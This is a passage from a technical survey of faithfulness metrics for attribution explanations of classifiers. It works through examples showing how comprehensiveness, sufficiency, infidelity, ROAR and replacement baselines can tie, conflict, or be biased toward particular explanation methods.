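The second model classifies the four-word review "a superb, wonderful film". Its score for "positive" is 0.95 if "superb" or "wonderful" is present and 0.50 otherwise. The table gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency for five of the 24 possible word rankings, for $k$ from 1 to 4, where $k$ is the number of top words removed or kept.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness at $k$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 (higher is better) | Sufficiency at $k$ = 1, 2, 3, 4 (lower is better) |
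|---|---|---|
| superb, a, film, wonderful | 0, 0, 0, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| wonderful, film, a, superb | 0, 0, 0, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| superb, wonderful, a, film | 0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| wonderful, superb, film, a | 0, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| a, film, superb, wonderful | 0, 0, 0, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0 |

The first two rankings are exact opposites, with a Kendall's tau of −1, but they tie on every faithfulness score. The model's output stays at 0.95 as long as either "superb" or "wonderful" remains. Each ranking puts one of these words first and the other last, so removing words in ranked order lowers the output only when none are left. Keeping just the top word preserves the output, so sufficiency is always zero.

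Such rankings could easily occur in practice. Occlusion gives every word in this review a zero, because no single deletion changes the score. If a researcher orders tied words at random, as Huang and colleagues did, occlusion can produce either of the two opposite rankings.

The metrics distinguish some of these rankings. The last, which starts with two irrelevant words, scores worse than the others on sufficiency, and the third and fourth score well on comprehensiveness because they place both decisive words at the top. But the third and fourth tie with each other even though their tau is only 1/3, and no ranking can beat them because removing one word never lowers the score.

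This tie between the best rankings is less troubling than the lower-scoring tie between the first pair. The model treats "superb" and "wonderful" alike, so any ranking must put one of them first arbitrarily, and both of the best rankings have the same top two words. But a reader who looks only at the first word would get a different reason from each. A researcher who compares the first pair by score has no basis for choosing between the two methods, and may not realise that better rankings exist.

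A trained network would rarely produce exact ties like these, because deleting even the word "a" usually shifts a probability slightly. A shift of perhaps 0.001 could then decide between two opposite rankings. Exact ties become common again when a model reports only a few round values, as ChatGPT did with its stated confidence.

### Why many rankings share a score

A text of $L$ words has $2^L$ versions in which each word is either kept or removed, and a faithfulness metric tests few of them. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022), comprehensiveness removes the words one at a time in ranked order, and sufficiency adds them in the same order. Each metric uses $L+1$ versions, but both include the full and empty texts, so together they use $2L$ distinct versions. That is 8 of 16 for the four-word review, and 38 of 524,288 for a sentence of 19 words,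 the average length in the paper's experiments. Two rankings tie whenever the model gives the same outputs for the versions one ranking uses as for the corresponding versions the other uses.

Both metrics also ignore the importance numbers and use only the order of the words. An attribution that gives "superb" 0.60 and "film" 0.02 scores the same as one that gives them 0.31 and 0.30, if both rank all the words in the same order. So there are at most $L!$ possible scores, one for each order, and often far fewer. In the second model, the scores depend only on which positions the two decisive words occupy, so the 24 rankings produce six different sets of scores, each shared by four rankings.

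Some rankings are certain to tie, whatever the model. In a 100-word review, DeYoung and colleagues' five cuts, from the top 1% to the top 50%, divide a ranking into bands: the top word, the next 4, the next 5, the next 10, the next 30 and the last 50. The order within a band affects neither metric. Reversing the order inside every band therefore leaves both scores unchanged, although tau between the old and new rankings is only about 0.30. Most of the reversed pairs are far down the list, so a reader of the top few words would notice little beyond the reversed order of words two to five.

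Zhou and Shah ask why we shouldn't search for the ranking that scores best on a metric, if that metric really measures the quality of an explanation. They did this for RoBERTa on film-review sentences, building rankings one word at a time and keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. LIME, the best of the established methods, scored 0.682 and 0.033, while a random ranking scored 0.218 and 0.212. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already searched for explanations that optimise either metric, choosing a separate set of words for each number of words to keep.

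Searching settles whether a better-scoring explanation was available, which Huang and colleagues could not say about ChatGPT, but several explanations can tie for the best score. On the four-word review, a perfect search would return one of four equally good rankings, and its user would not learn about the other three unless the program reported ties. Zhou and Shah noted that redundant words cause problems for metrics that remove only one word. Their example is a review that calls a film "great, superb and beautiful", and they point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this fault by removing several words. In the second model, removing several words rewards a ranking with both decisive words at the top, but still gives the two opposite rankings the same score. Adding more metrics could break such ties, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria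 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard metrics can also give higher scores to opposite explanations.

Several explanations of a network's internal workings can also fit it equally well. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on its own, and then work out what each piece of the circuit computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that always gave the right answer, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, while training a network on several tasks at once reduced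 the number. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, and the researchers could not search the rest. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to vanish with size should have to show that it does. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any circuit that reliably helps to predict or control the network may be enough for those purposes, but someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer must still choose among thousands of incompatible explanations.

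## Faithfulness metrics that prefer different explanations

For the four-word review, two opposite rankings tied on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Metrics can also contradict each other, so that the explanation that scores best on one scores worst on another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a four-feature model that can be checked by hand, and then ask what such a contradiction means.

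### Three explanations and three winners

The proof uses comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, a metric that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019. Unlike the other two, infidelity uses the importance numbers themselves and treats them as forecasts. If an explanation gives two words 0.30 and 0.20, removing both should lower the model score by 0.50. Infidelity is the average squared error of these forecasts over a chosen set of alterations:

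$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of importance numbers, and $I$ lists how much to subtract from each feature. The forecast $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of each importance number times the amount subtracted from its feature. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means every forecast was exact.

Each feature of the model is either on or off, and the input to explain has all four on. These are the scores the proof needs:

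| Features that are on | Model score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All except 1 | 8 |
| All except 2 | 17 |
| All except 3 | 18 |
| All except 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |

Dividing everything by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without affecting any comparison. Shanklin and colleagues compare three attributions, labelled A, B and C below. They use the top two features to compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and remove one feature at a time to compute infidelity.

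| Attribution | Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Removing features 1 to 4 separately lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. These drops match A's attributions, so A is the explanation occlusion would produce, and its infidelity is zero. B's predicted drops are off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its squared errors add up to 102 and average 25.5. C's are off by 10, 2, 2 and 2, for an average squared error of 28. B wins on sufficiency because its top two features score 7 on their own, a drop of 20 − 7 = 13. C wins on comprehensiveness because removing its top two features leaves a score of 1, a drop of 20 − 1 = 19.

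Each metric therefore ranks a different attribution first, and infidelity and comprehensiveness put the three attributions in opposite orders. The metrics disagree because the features interact. Removing feature 1 lowers the model's score by far the most while the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing by themselves. This gives A a poor sufficiency score and C a good comprehensiveness score, since removing C's top two features leaves only features 1 and 2. If each feature added a fixed positive amount to the model's score, no attribution could beat one that listed those amounts on any of the three metrics.

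Infidelity also depends on the scale of an explanation's numbers. Multiplying all of A's numbers by ten raises its infidelity from 0 to about 3,200 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Comparing methods by infidelity therefore involves comparing the size of their numbers, which nearly all of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees rejected.

Shanklin and colleagues chose the model's scores to produce these reversals. The proof shows that the metrics can conflict, but only experiments can establish whether they do in trained models.

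### Six metrics on text classifiers

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of one prediction by a small convolutional network (CNN) trained on film-review sentences. The input was "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and the explanations came from LIME, occlusion, the gradient and integrated gradients. On sufficiency, occlusion ranked first, integrated gradients second, the gradient third and LIME last. On removal needed, the share of words that must be removed before the label changes, LIME ranked first and occlusion last, with the other two unchanged.

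Chan and colleagues did not report how often such reversals occur. To decide which metric to trust, they proposed judging each one by its "diagnosticity", the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, they paired each real explanation with random numbers and assumed that the real one was almost always more faithful. They tested 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and the CNN. The table shows averages over the datasets. Monotonicity is the only metric here that Huang and colleagues did not use. It measures the correlation between the importance numbers and the model's score as words are put back into the text, starting with the least important.

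| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Removal needed | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Deletion correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Top-word flips | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because these metrics have the highest averages and need few runs. They attribute the weaker result for the "removal needed" metric partly to the models' bias. If a model gives an empty text the same label as the full text, removing words is less likely to change the label, however good the explanation is.

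The figure for top-word flips is below 50% mostly because ties count against the metric. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations in a pair usually fail the test and tie. This makes the metric nearly useless for comparing two explanations of one text, although its average over many texts can still differ between methods.

Even the best metric scored random numbers at least as well as the real explanation in almost a quarter of the pairs. Some of these may be failures of the explanation rather than the metric. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate of diagnosticity is off by no more than the chance that a real explanation is no better than the random one. They did not measure that chance, though, and a plain gradient on BERT may well be a poor explanation.

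Diagnosticity also doesn't resolve the conflict over the cop story. Two metrics could both distinguish LIME and occlusion from random numbers every time and still disagree about whether LIME or occlusion is better. The recommended pair of metrics can conflict too, as it did over B and C, and over attention and the gradient in DeYoung and colleagues' film-review results.

### Metrics for images and tables

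An average over a whole dataset can hide how unreliable a metric is for one prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) separates whether a method is faithful in general from whether one particular explanation is. People who must justify a single decision need to know whether the explanation of that decision is faithful.

They trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as dogs and trucks, with 86% accuracy on unseen ones. They then scored four attribution methods, including the gradient, gradient times input and Deep-SHAP, along with an edge detector that ignores the network. One metric changes pixels in order, starting with the most important, and averages the fall in the model's score, much like comprehensiveness. A variant starts with the least important pixels, so a small fall is better. Another metric changes one pixel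 at a time and correlates the effect with the pixel's assigned importance. They replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their tests from psychology, where researchers have to check a questionnaire without knowing anyone's true personality. They asked three questions about the metrics:

- Does a metric rank the attribution methods in the same order for every photograph? They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for chance.
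- When one method's score is high for a photograph, are the other methods' scores on the same metric high too?
- Do two metrics give high scores to the same explanations from a single method?

They concluded that the metrics can be unreliable for individual photographs, that details such as the replacement colour can change the results substantially, and that the metrics did not measure the same notion of faithfulness. The study covers one network and one dataset. Also, if a metric ranks the explanation methods differently from one photograph to the next, that does not necessarily mean the metric is unreliable, because the gradient might really explain one photograph better and Deep-SHAP another. The comparison between metrics avoids this problem, since both metrics score the same explanation of the same photograph.

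Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared metrics on five tabular datasets, including loan applications and features of spam emails. They produced 13 sets of explanations for each neural network: Deep-SHAP, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients with four baselines each, plus random numbers. They ranked the 13 by three metrics:

- Prediction gap adds small random changes to the top $k$ features and averages the size of the change in the output.
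- Ablation alters features in ranked order and tracks how fast the model's performance falls.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of one set of explanations with the shapes of the others, and gives the best score to the set that is most like the rest.

Barr and colleagues correlated the rankings in three ways and found "little consensus" among the metrics each time. But ablation and prediction gap ranked the same three explanations highest, in the same order, on all five datasets. Bottleneck distance shared only 4 of its 15 top picks with them, and random picks would have shared between three and four.

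Bottleneck distance measures agreement between explanations, because it never tests an explanation against the model. Barr and colleagues acknowledge that it has no built-in notion of "faithful" and will probably select a poor explanation if most of the candidates are poor. Its conflict with the other two metrics is therefore weak evidence that faithfulness metrics disagree. Ablation and prediction gap did differ lower in the rankings, but this matters less to someone who only wants the best explanation.

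Prediction gap also has problems. On the spam data, which has 57 features, Barr and colleagues varied $k$ for integrated gradients and found that the best baseline changed after $k$ = 11 and again after $k$ = 41. With one type of random change, random numbers also scored better on prediction gap than integrated gradients with a median baseline did. In a separate check, they reassigned a growing share of a simple linear model's correct explanations to the wrong inputs. Only ablation's score worsened steadily as that share grew.

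### Scores for language models' explanations

The metrics above score attributions, but researchers also use faithfulness metrics to score language models' written explanations of their answers. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two such pass-or-fail metrics to four models' explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

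On average, 104 explanations passed only the first metric and 46 passed only the second. If one metric were just a stricter version of the other, one of these numbers would be zero, so a difference in strictness explains only part of the disagreement.

Metrics can also conflict about explanations of a model's internal activity. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as thousands of features, few of which are active at once. The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from these features whether a film-review sentence was positive. They then computed each feature's SHAP value for the probe and averaged it over 2,000 sentences.

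To test the results, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2, one at a time, and recorded how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. They then calculated two rank correlations between the features' scores and their effects. One compares only their sizes, and the other also takes their signs into account.

| Score for each feature | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
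|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP values tracked only the size of the effect, while the probe's own weights tracked only its direction. The other two correlations, between SHAP values and direction and between the weights and size, were not statistically distinguishable from zero. The more faithful score therefore depends on whether the test counts the sign of the effect, even with the same features and interventions.

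Averaging probably explains why SHAP failed on direction. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activity in the 2,000 evaluated sentences and in a reference sample of 100. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign largely due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activity of 0.50 in the reference sample. Its average SHAP value is 0.04 if its average activity in the evaluated sentences is 0.52, and −0.04 if it is 0.48. SHAP values for individual sentences tracked direction better. Among features active in the sentence, their correlation with the direction of the effect of switching a feature off averaged 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged values.

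The SHAP values also describe the probe, while the test measures GPT-2, so a SHAP value could be exactly right about the probe and still fail the test if GPT-2 uses the feature differently. The correlations are also fragile. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random samples of 20 features, no result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input can give different answers when the probe is nonlinear. In that setting, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated significantly with the direction of the effects. This is direct evidence that agreement between methods does not establish faithfulness.

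### Searching for the best possible score

Two properties of a metric make Zhou and Shah's search for the best-scoring ranking of words practical. A metric is value-agnostic if its score depends only on how the words are ranked. It is additive if its score is a sum with one term for each step down the ranking, which lets a program score an unfinished ranking.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have both properties. A sentence of 19 words has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to test. Zhou and Shah's search tests only about 16,000 partial rankings, but it may miss the best ranking.

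Infidelity is not value-agnostic, but when it removes one feature at a time, finding the best-scoring explanation requires no search. Occlusion always scores best, because infidelity measures how well an explanation predicts the drops in the model's output, and occlusion's values are those drops. For the same reason, occlusion should get a perfect 1 on the deletion correlation. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that occlusion is the better explanation.

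This bias affects Chan and colleagues' results for the deletion correlation. Their real explanations came from six methods, including occlusion, so the metric was nearly certain to rank about a sixth of the pairs correctly. Without those pairs, its diagnosticity on BERT would fall from 67% to about 60%.

Searching does not resolve a conflict between metrics, since each search finds the explanation that scores best on its own metric. Zhou and Shah show that a program can also search for the explanation with the highest value of comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. In the four-feature model, this value is −5 for A, 2 for B and 5 for C, so C wins. But the subtraction gives the two metrics equal weight, and B would win if sufficiency counted more than four times as much as comprehensiveness.

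### Measurement error or an incomplete definition

Researchers disagree about what these conflicts mean. On one view, faithfulness is a single property and the metrics measure it badly. The tests that Tomsett and colleagues borrowed from psychology fit this view. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adopts two of them on the grounds that a metric must give consistent results to be accepted as valid, although consistency alone does not make it valid. Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity also assumes that one of two explanations is more faithful and that a better metric would identify it more often.

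Much of the evidence suggests that faithfulness metrics conflict because some of them are faulty. The higher scores that prediction gap gives random numbers do not reflect a defensible alternative idea of faithfulness, and neither does the deletion correlation of 0.00 that Huang and colleagues reported for occlusion. Metrics can also go wrong when an altered input is unlike the model's training data. Better measurement should reduce these conflicts, and researchers can look for faulty metrics by testing them on explanations whose quality they already know.

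However, better measurement cannot remove the conflict in the four-feature model. Its scores are calculated exactly, without sampling, yet A, B and C each score best on one metric. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of highlighted words does not state a claim. Highlighting "superb" could mean that the prediction depends on "superb", or that "superb" is enough to produce it. In a review that also contains "wonderful", the second claim can be true and the first false.

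They argue that every metric fills this gap by making three choices, which they write as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, $\ell$ evaluates the model's response to each one against the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. They rewrote eight existing metrics in this form and showed that each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does. The table describes five of the eight.

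| Metric | What the explanation claims | Which inputs test the claim | How the results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | its numbers forecast the fall in the score | the input with chosen alterations | average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | larger numbers go with larger falls | the input with random sets of features replaced | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the prediction depends on the top words | the input without those words | one result, or an average over several cuts |
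| Prediction gap | disturbing the top features moves the score | the input with random changes to those features | average size of the change |
| Sufficiency | the top words are enough | the input with only those words | one result, or an average over several cuts |

Changing just one of these choices can alter a result. Computing infidelity in the four-feature model by removing the four pairs in the table of scores, instead of single features, gives 89.25 for A, 113.25 for B and 107.25 for C. A still ranks first, but C now ranks second and B third.

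Barr and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Ablation and prediction gap both test whether the model depends on the top features, and they produced the same top three every time. The cop story is harder to classify. The sufficiency metric keeps the top words and the removal-needed metric deletes them, so they test different claims. But both also run the network on sentence fragments, which could produce misleading scores.

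Shanklin and colleagues accept that incomplete definitions can exist alongside measurement error and disputes over what faithfulness itself means. For example, someone might hold that an explanation must describe the model's internal computation, however well it predicts the outputs. The researchers argue that the eight metrics they examined do not differ in this way, because all of them judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. But their framework admits only metrics of that kind and leaves out tests that retrain the model or change its internal activity, as the GPT-2 experiment did. The agreement among the eight is therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

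The framework's formal conditions also cannot identify a bad metric. Comprehensiveness with its sign reversed meets all of them, even though it would reward explanations whose top words make no difference to the prediction. The reason for rejecting it has to come from what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point about their framework in general, and use lenders' reasons for refusing credit to illustrate how a purpose can narrow the choice.

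The two views lead to different remedies. If a conflict shrinks when researchers use more samples or more natural alterations, measurement error caused at least part of it. If it persists as the scores become more exact, researchers have to decide which claim they want to test. Some choices are hard to assign to either view. Tomsett and colleagues' replacement colours could give two estimates of the effect of a missing pixel, or they could represent two definitions of "missing". Shanklin and colleagues leave such cases open.

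### Reporting several metrics

Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to use several metrics and report where the metrics disagree. Using several metrics can rule out some explanations. A does worse than both B and C on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a reader who cares about those two properties can drop A without deciding which matters more, but still has to choose between B and C.

More metrics do not always mean more evidence. Ablation and prediction gap test nearly the same claim, so counting them separately gives that claim double weight. The winner can also depend on how the metrics are combined, which a single combined score would not show. If we rank A, B and C on each of the three metrics in the proof and average the ranks, B wins, but C wins on the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

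Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind a metric and the reasons for them. A developer who wants to know whether a classifier would still call a review positive without the word "superb" needs comprehensiveness, while one who wants the shortest extract that produces the same label needs sufficiency. Choosing the metric before computing any scores prevents researchers from trying several and reporting only the one on which their own method scores best.

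## How the way of removing words changes the scores

The formula for comprehensiveness does not specify what the model should read in place of the removed words. Researchers use several replacements, and the same explanation of the same prediction can score differently under each.

### Four replacements for a word

Suppose an explanation ranks "superb" as the most important word in the review "The acting is superb and the ending moved me". A researcher could remove the word in several ways.

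| Replacement | What the model reads | What the fall in the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The acting is and the ending moved me" | the effect of a shorter, ungrammatical sentence |
| Mask token | the sentence with a marker for a hidden word | the effect of knowing that a word is there but not which one |
| Zero or average embedding | the sentence with numbers that match no real word | the effect of moving the word's numbers to a chosen neutral point |
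| Plausible words | "The acting is good...", "The acting is poor..." and so on | the effect of "superb" compared with the words likely to stand there |

The last method uses a second language model to predict the missing word from the rest of the sentence, then averages the classifier's scores over the predictions. Say the classifier gives the original review, which contains "superb", a score of 0.95. If the second model gives "good" a probability of 80% and "poor" 20%, and the classifier scores those versions 0.93 and 0.60, the average is 0.86 and the fall is 0.09. Cutting the word out might lower the score to 0.75, a fall of 0.20. Both figures can be correct, because "superb" adds little to the praise that the rest of the review already suggests, but the classifier's score still drops sharply when the sentence is broken.

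### A replacement that reverses the order of methods

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, studied 11 ways of replacing pixels in photographs, including random noise, single values such as zero or the average, and pixels shuffled or averaged within a small area. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to the image classifier ResNet-50 and scored them on two metrics. Deletion replaces pixels from most to least important and adds up the model's scores along the way, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts with a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher total is better.

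The order of the methods on Deletion depended heavily on the replacement. Picard and colleagues argue that this can happen even with a linear model, and a two-feature example confirms it. For the model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the input (1, 5), the score is 8. The gradient is 3 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first. Gradient times input gives 3 and 5, so it ranks $x_2$ first. The table shows the model's score after changing one feature and then both.

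| Ranking | Deletion total when "removed" means set to 0 | Deletion total when "removed" means lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ($x_1$ first) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Gradient times input ($x_2$ first) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 7 + 4 = 11 |

Gradient times input, which measures a feature's whole contribution, scores higher than the gradient when features are set to zero. The gradient measures the effect per unit, and it scores higher when every feature is reduced by the same amount. Han and colleagues saw a similar difference in their life-expectancy network when they switched from zeros to noise.

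Picard and colleagues use a different second replacement, which adds random noise between 0 and 1. This noise raises each feature by 0.5 on average, so disturbing $x_1$ first pushes the score up fastest and gives the gradient's ranking the worse Deletion total (19.5 against 18.5). They mistakenly claim that this ranking has the best Deletion score, but their conclusion that the best method depends on the replacement still holds, as the table shows.

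Insertion gave a much steadier order, but Picard and colleagues do not regard this as a sign of quality. They measured how far the network's internal response to each altered image was from its response to the nearest training image. About 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, whereas most of the Deletion score came from images closer to it. Insertion may therefore favour whichever method makes the image recognisable again soonest.

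None of the existing replacements tested both removed the evidence and kept the image ordinary. For most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even from an image that contained only the replacement, so a blank image is not neutral to a network. Filling the gap with realistic content keeps the image ordinary but can leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background will probably paint more snow.

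They solve this by computing a separate replacement image for each network, designed to bring the activity just before its final layer close to zero. This image achieved a better compromise than the others, but the comparison favours it because they judged how well each image removed evidence by how weak the network's outputs became. They did not try the method on text.

### Inputs unlike the training data

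*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* examines the same difficulty in text. Its thought experiment uses a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking measures a word's importance by subtracting the model's score for a lone mask token from its score for the word. The training data never included a lone mask token, so the mask's score depends largely on the network's random starting values and other settings. If one training run gives the mask 0.30 and another gives it 0.80, a word that scores 0.95 in both has an importance of 0.65 in the first and 0.15 in the second.

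In both runs, the fall in the score is a real response by the model to the mask. The paper objects that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the fall mostly doesn't reflect that.

The researchers also tested which replacements disturb a model least. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from film-review sentences and sentence pairs, and recorded how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa fell. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with a setting that stops the model from attending to the removed words. With zero embeddings, BERT's accuracy on the film reviews fell up to 10 percentage points further than with mask tokens. Plausible words often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best option, even though they produce the most natural text. The researchers treat lost accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but a plausible word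 can also lower accuracy by adding false evidence, as when "poor" replaces "superb".

Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. Each batch of training examples includes a second copy with most of the words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on incomplete ones by as much as 22.9.

Training models on incomplete texts also changed which explanation method scored better. On pairs of sentences, the researchers compared LIME with Anchors, which searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with ordinary models (0.12 against 0.20), but worse with models trained on incomplete texts (0.31 against 0.27). The reversal does not prove that the scores for the ordinary models were wrong, because the explanations describe different models.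 A developer can adopt the retrained model and explain that one, but an outsider who needs to explain a model already in use cannot.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images after each removal. The more accuracy falls, the better the explanation method.

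Retraining a network on altered images helps distinguish the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images, since the remaining pixels held enough information to classify most of them.

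Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show how removing features without retraining can mislead. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until all 12 were gone. On photographs, the gradient and integrated gradients looked useful without retraining but did no better than a random ranking under ROAR. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image did much better than random.

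However, ROAR doesn't test the network that produced the explanations, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a classifier might rely only on "superb" even though every positive review contains both "superb" and "wonderful". A correct explanation ranks "superb" first. After "superb" is removed from every review, a new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation scores badly. ROAR measures whether the removed features held information that the rest of the input lacks. It also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a single decision is faithful.

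Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area (*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*). On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. The rectangle therefore scores as a far better explanation, even though neither choice uses any information about the network.

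They then blurred the output of attribution methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. The blur did not depend on the network or the image, so it could not add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Some of this gain could be legitimate, because blurring can average away noise that had scrambled a useful ranking. That cannot explain the results for random rectangles, which had no useful ranking to recover, so ROAR must at least partly measure shape.

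### Scores that reward keeping more words

Retraining a large language model for every explanation method would take a lot of computation, so researchers who study generated text have looked for less drastic ways to remove words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduced soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which randomly blank out parts of each word's embedding in proportion to the word's importance. *ReAGent* (2024) applied them to models that generate text, and *Noiser* (2025) added the two scores together for its final faithfulness measure.

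Huang and Chan (2026) identified a flaw in these metrics in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. In the form they describe, soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance number, which is between 0 and 1, and sets the embeddings of the other words to zero. It then measures how much of the model's original output remains, from 0 (no more than with every word blanked) to 1 (all of it). A method that gives every word a high number keeps more of the text and can score well for that reason alone.

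Suppose a model's output for the review "a truly superb film" depends only on "superb". Keeping that word leaves the output unchanged, and removing it gives the same output as a blank text, so the average soft sufficiency equals the chance of keeping "superb". A sharp explanation gives "superb" a 0.49 chance of being kept and the other three words 0.09 each. A blunt one gives "superb" 0.56 and the others 0.84 each, so it scores higher even though it ranks the only word that matters last.

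| Explanation | Chance of keeping "superb" | Chance of keeping each other word | Words kept on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, original numbers | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Blunt, original numbers | 0.56 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 0.56 |
| Sharp, corrected | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.70 |
| Blunt, corrected | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.10 |

With the original numbers, the blunt explanation wins because it keeps four times as many words. The correction raises every number $s_i$ in an explanation of $m$ words to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average chance of keeping a word equals a target $\pi$:

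$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

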